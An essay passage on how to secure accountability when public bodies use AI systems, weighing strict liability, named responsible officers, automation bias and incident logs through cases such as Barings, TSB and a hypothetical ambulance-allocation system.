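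Other evidence conflicts with this. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had people divide money between themselves and others, deciding jointly with either another person or a computer. The kind of partner made no detectable difference to how responsible or guilty people felt, and hardly any to how selfishly they behaved. A machine that advises or does most of the work may affect people differently from one that only shares in the decision, but three experiments are too few to tell.

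Someone who feels less responsible may be just as responsible as before. The feeling still matters, because the tracing condition requires a person who accepts responsibility. People who feel responsible for an outcome are also more likely to check.

### What each remedy secures

Strict liability makes whoever sells or uses a system pay for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, apply a version of this to software. Victims must still show that a product was defective, but a court can presume a defect when the technology is too complicated for them to prove one.

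This is a good way to get money to people who need it. One dispute in the Tesla appeal is whether large awards also make products safer. An association of plaintiffs' attorneys says they encourage better products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*), while the three attorneys general say excessive awards discourage useful inventions. But compensation doesn't explain what went wrong, as the Boeing families found. It may not even reach the widow of the stroke patient in the health authority's rural district. Some district would have been short of ambulances under any budget, so a shortage in hers doesn't show that the system was defective.

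When a named officer is responsible for a decision, there is somebody to question if it goes wrong. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis (2026) states the principle that managers delegate "execution, not accountability", and cites the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank as a warning. Nick Leeson controlled both his trades and the office that processed them, and confused reporting lines left nobody clearly responsible for supervising him. Britain now makes senior bankers sign statements of their responsibilities, and regulators can punish those who don't take reasonable steps to meet them. In 2023 they fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. A supplier had done the work, but it was his job to make sure the supplier was ready.

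That seems fair because he had the authority to find out and to delay the migration. An officer without such powers would be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. The health authority's officer would need to be able to suspend the system, pay for independent tests and get answers from the developer.

Naming someone in advance may also make them more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But an officer may protect herself by always following the system, since a mistake made by following the best available forecast is easier to defend than one made by overruling it.

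Logs and investigations can show what happened if the right people can read them. Tesla's crash data helped the jury only because an outside expert recovered it. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records for incidents like the Medicare breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't sent its email. An authority that buys an AI system should therefore keep its own copy of the logs, and governments have good reason to make reporting compulsory.

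The widow could receive all three remedies. An insurer pays her, a named director meets her, and the logs record that the system moved two ambulances to the city because it forecast that they would save more lives there. Even then, nobody may have judged that trade-off before the budget took effect, and the board has time to judge perhaps a dozen choices a year. Spinellis would go further and not delegate important work if nobody in the organisation can assess its quality. The health authority would then have to give up some of the system's best forecasts or hire people who can test them.
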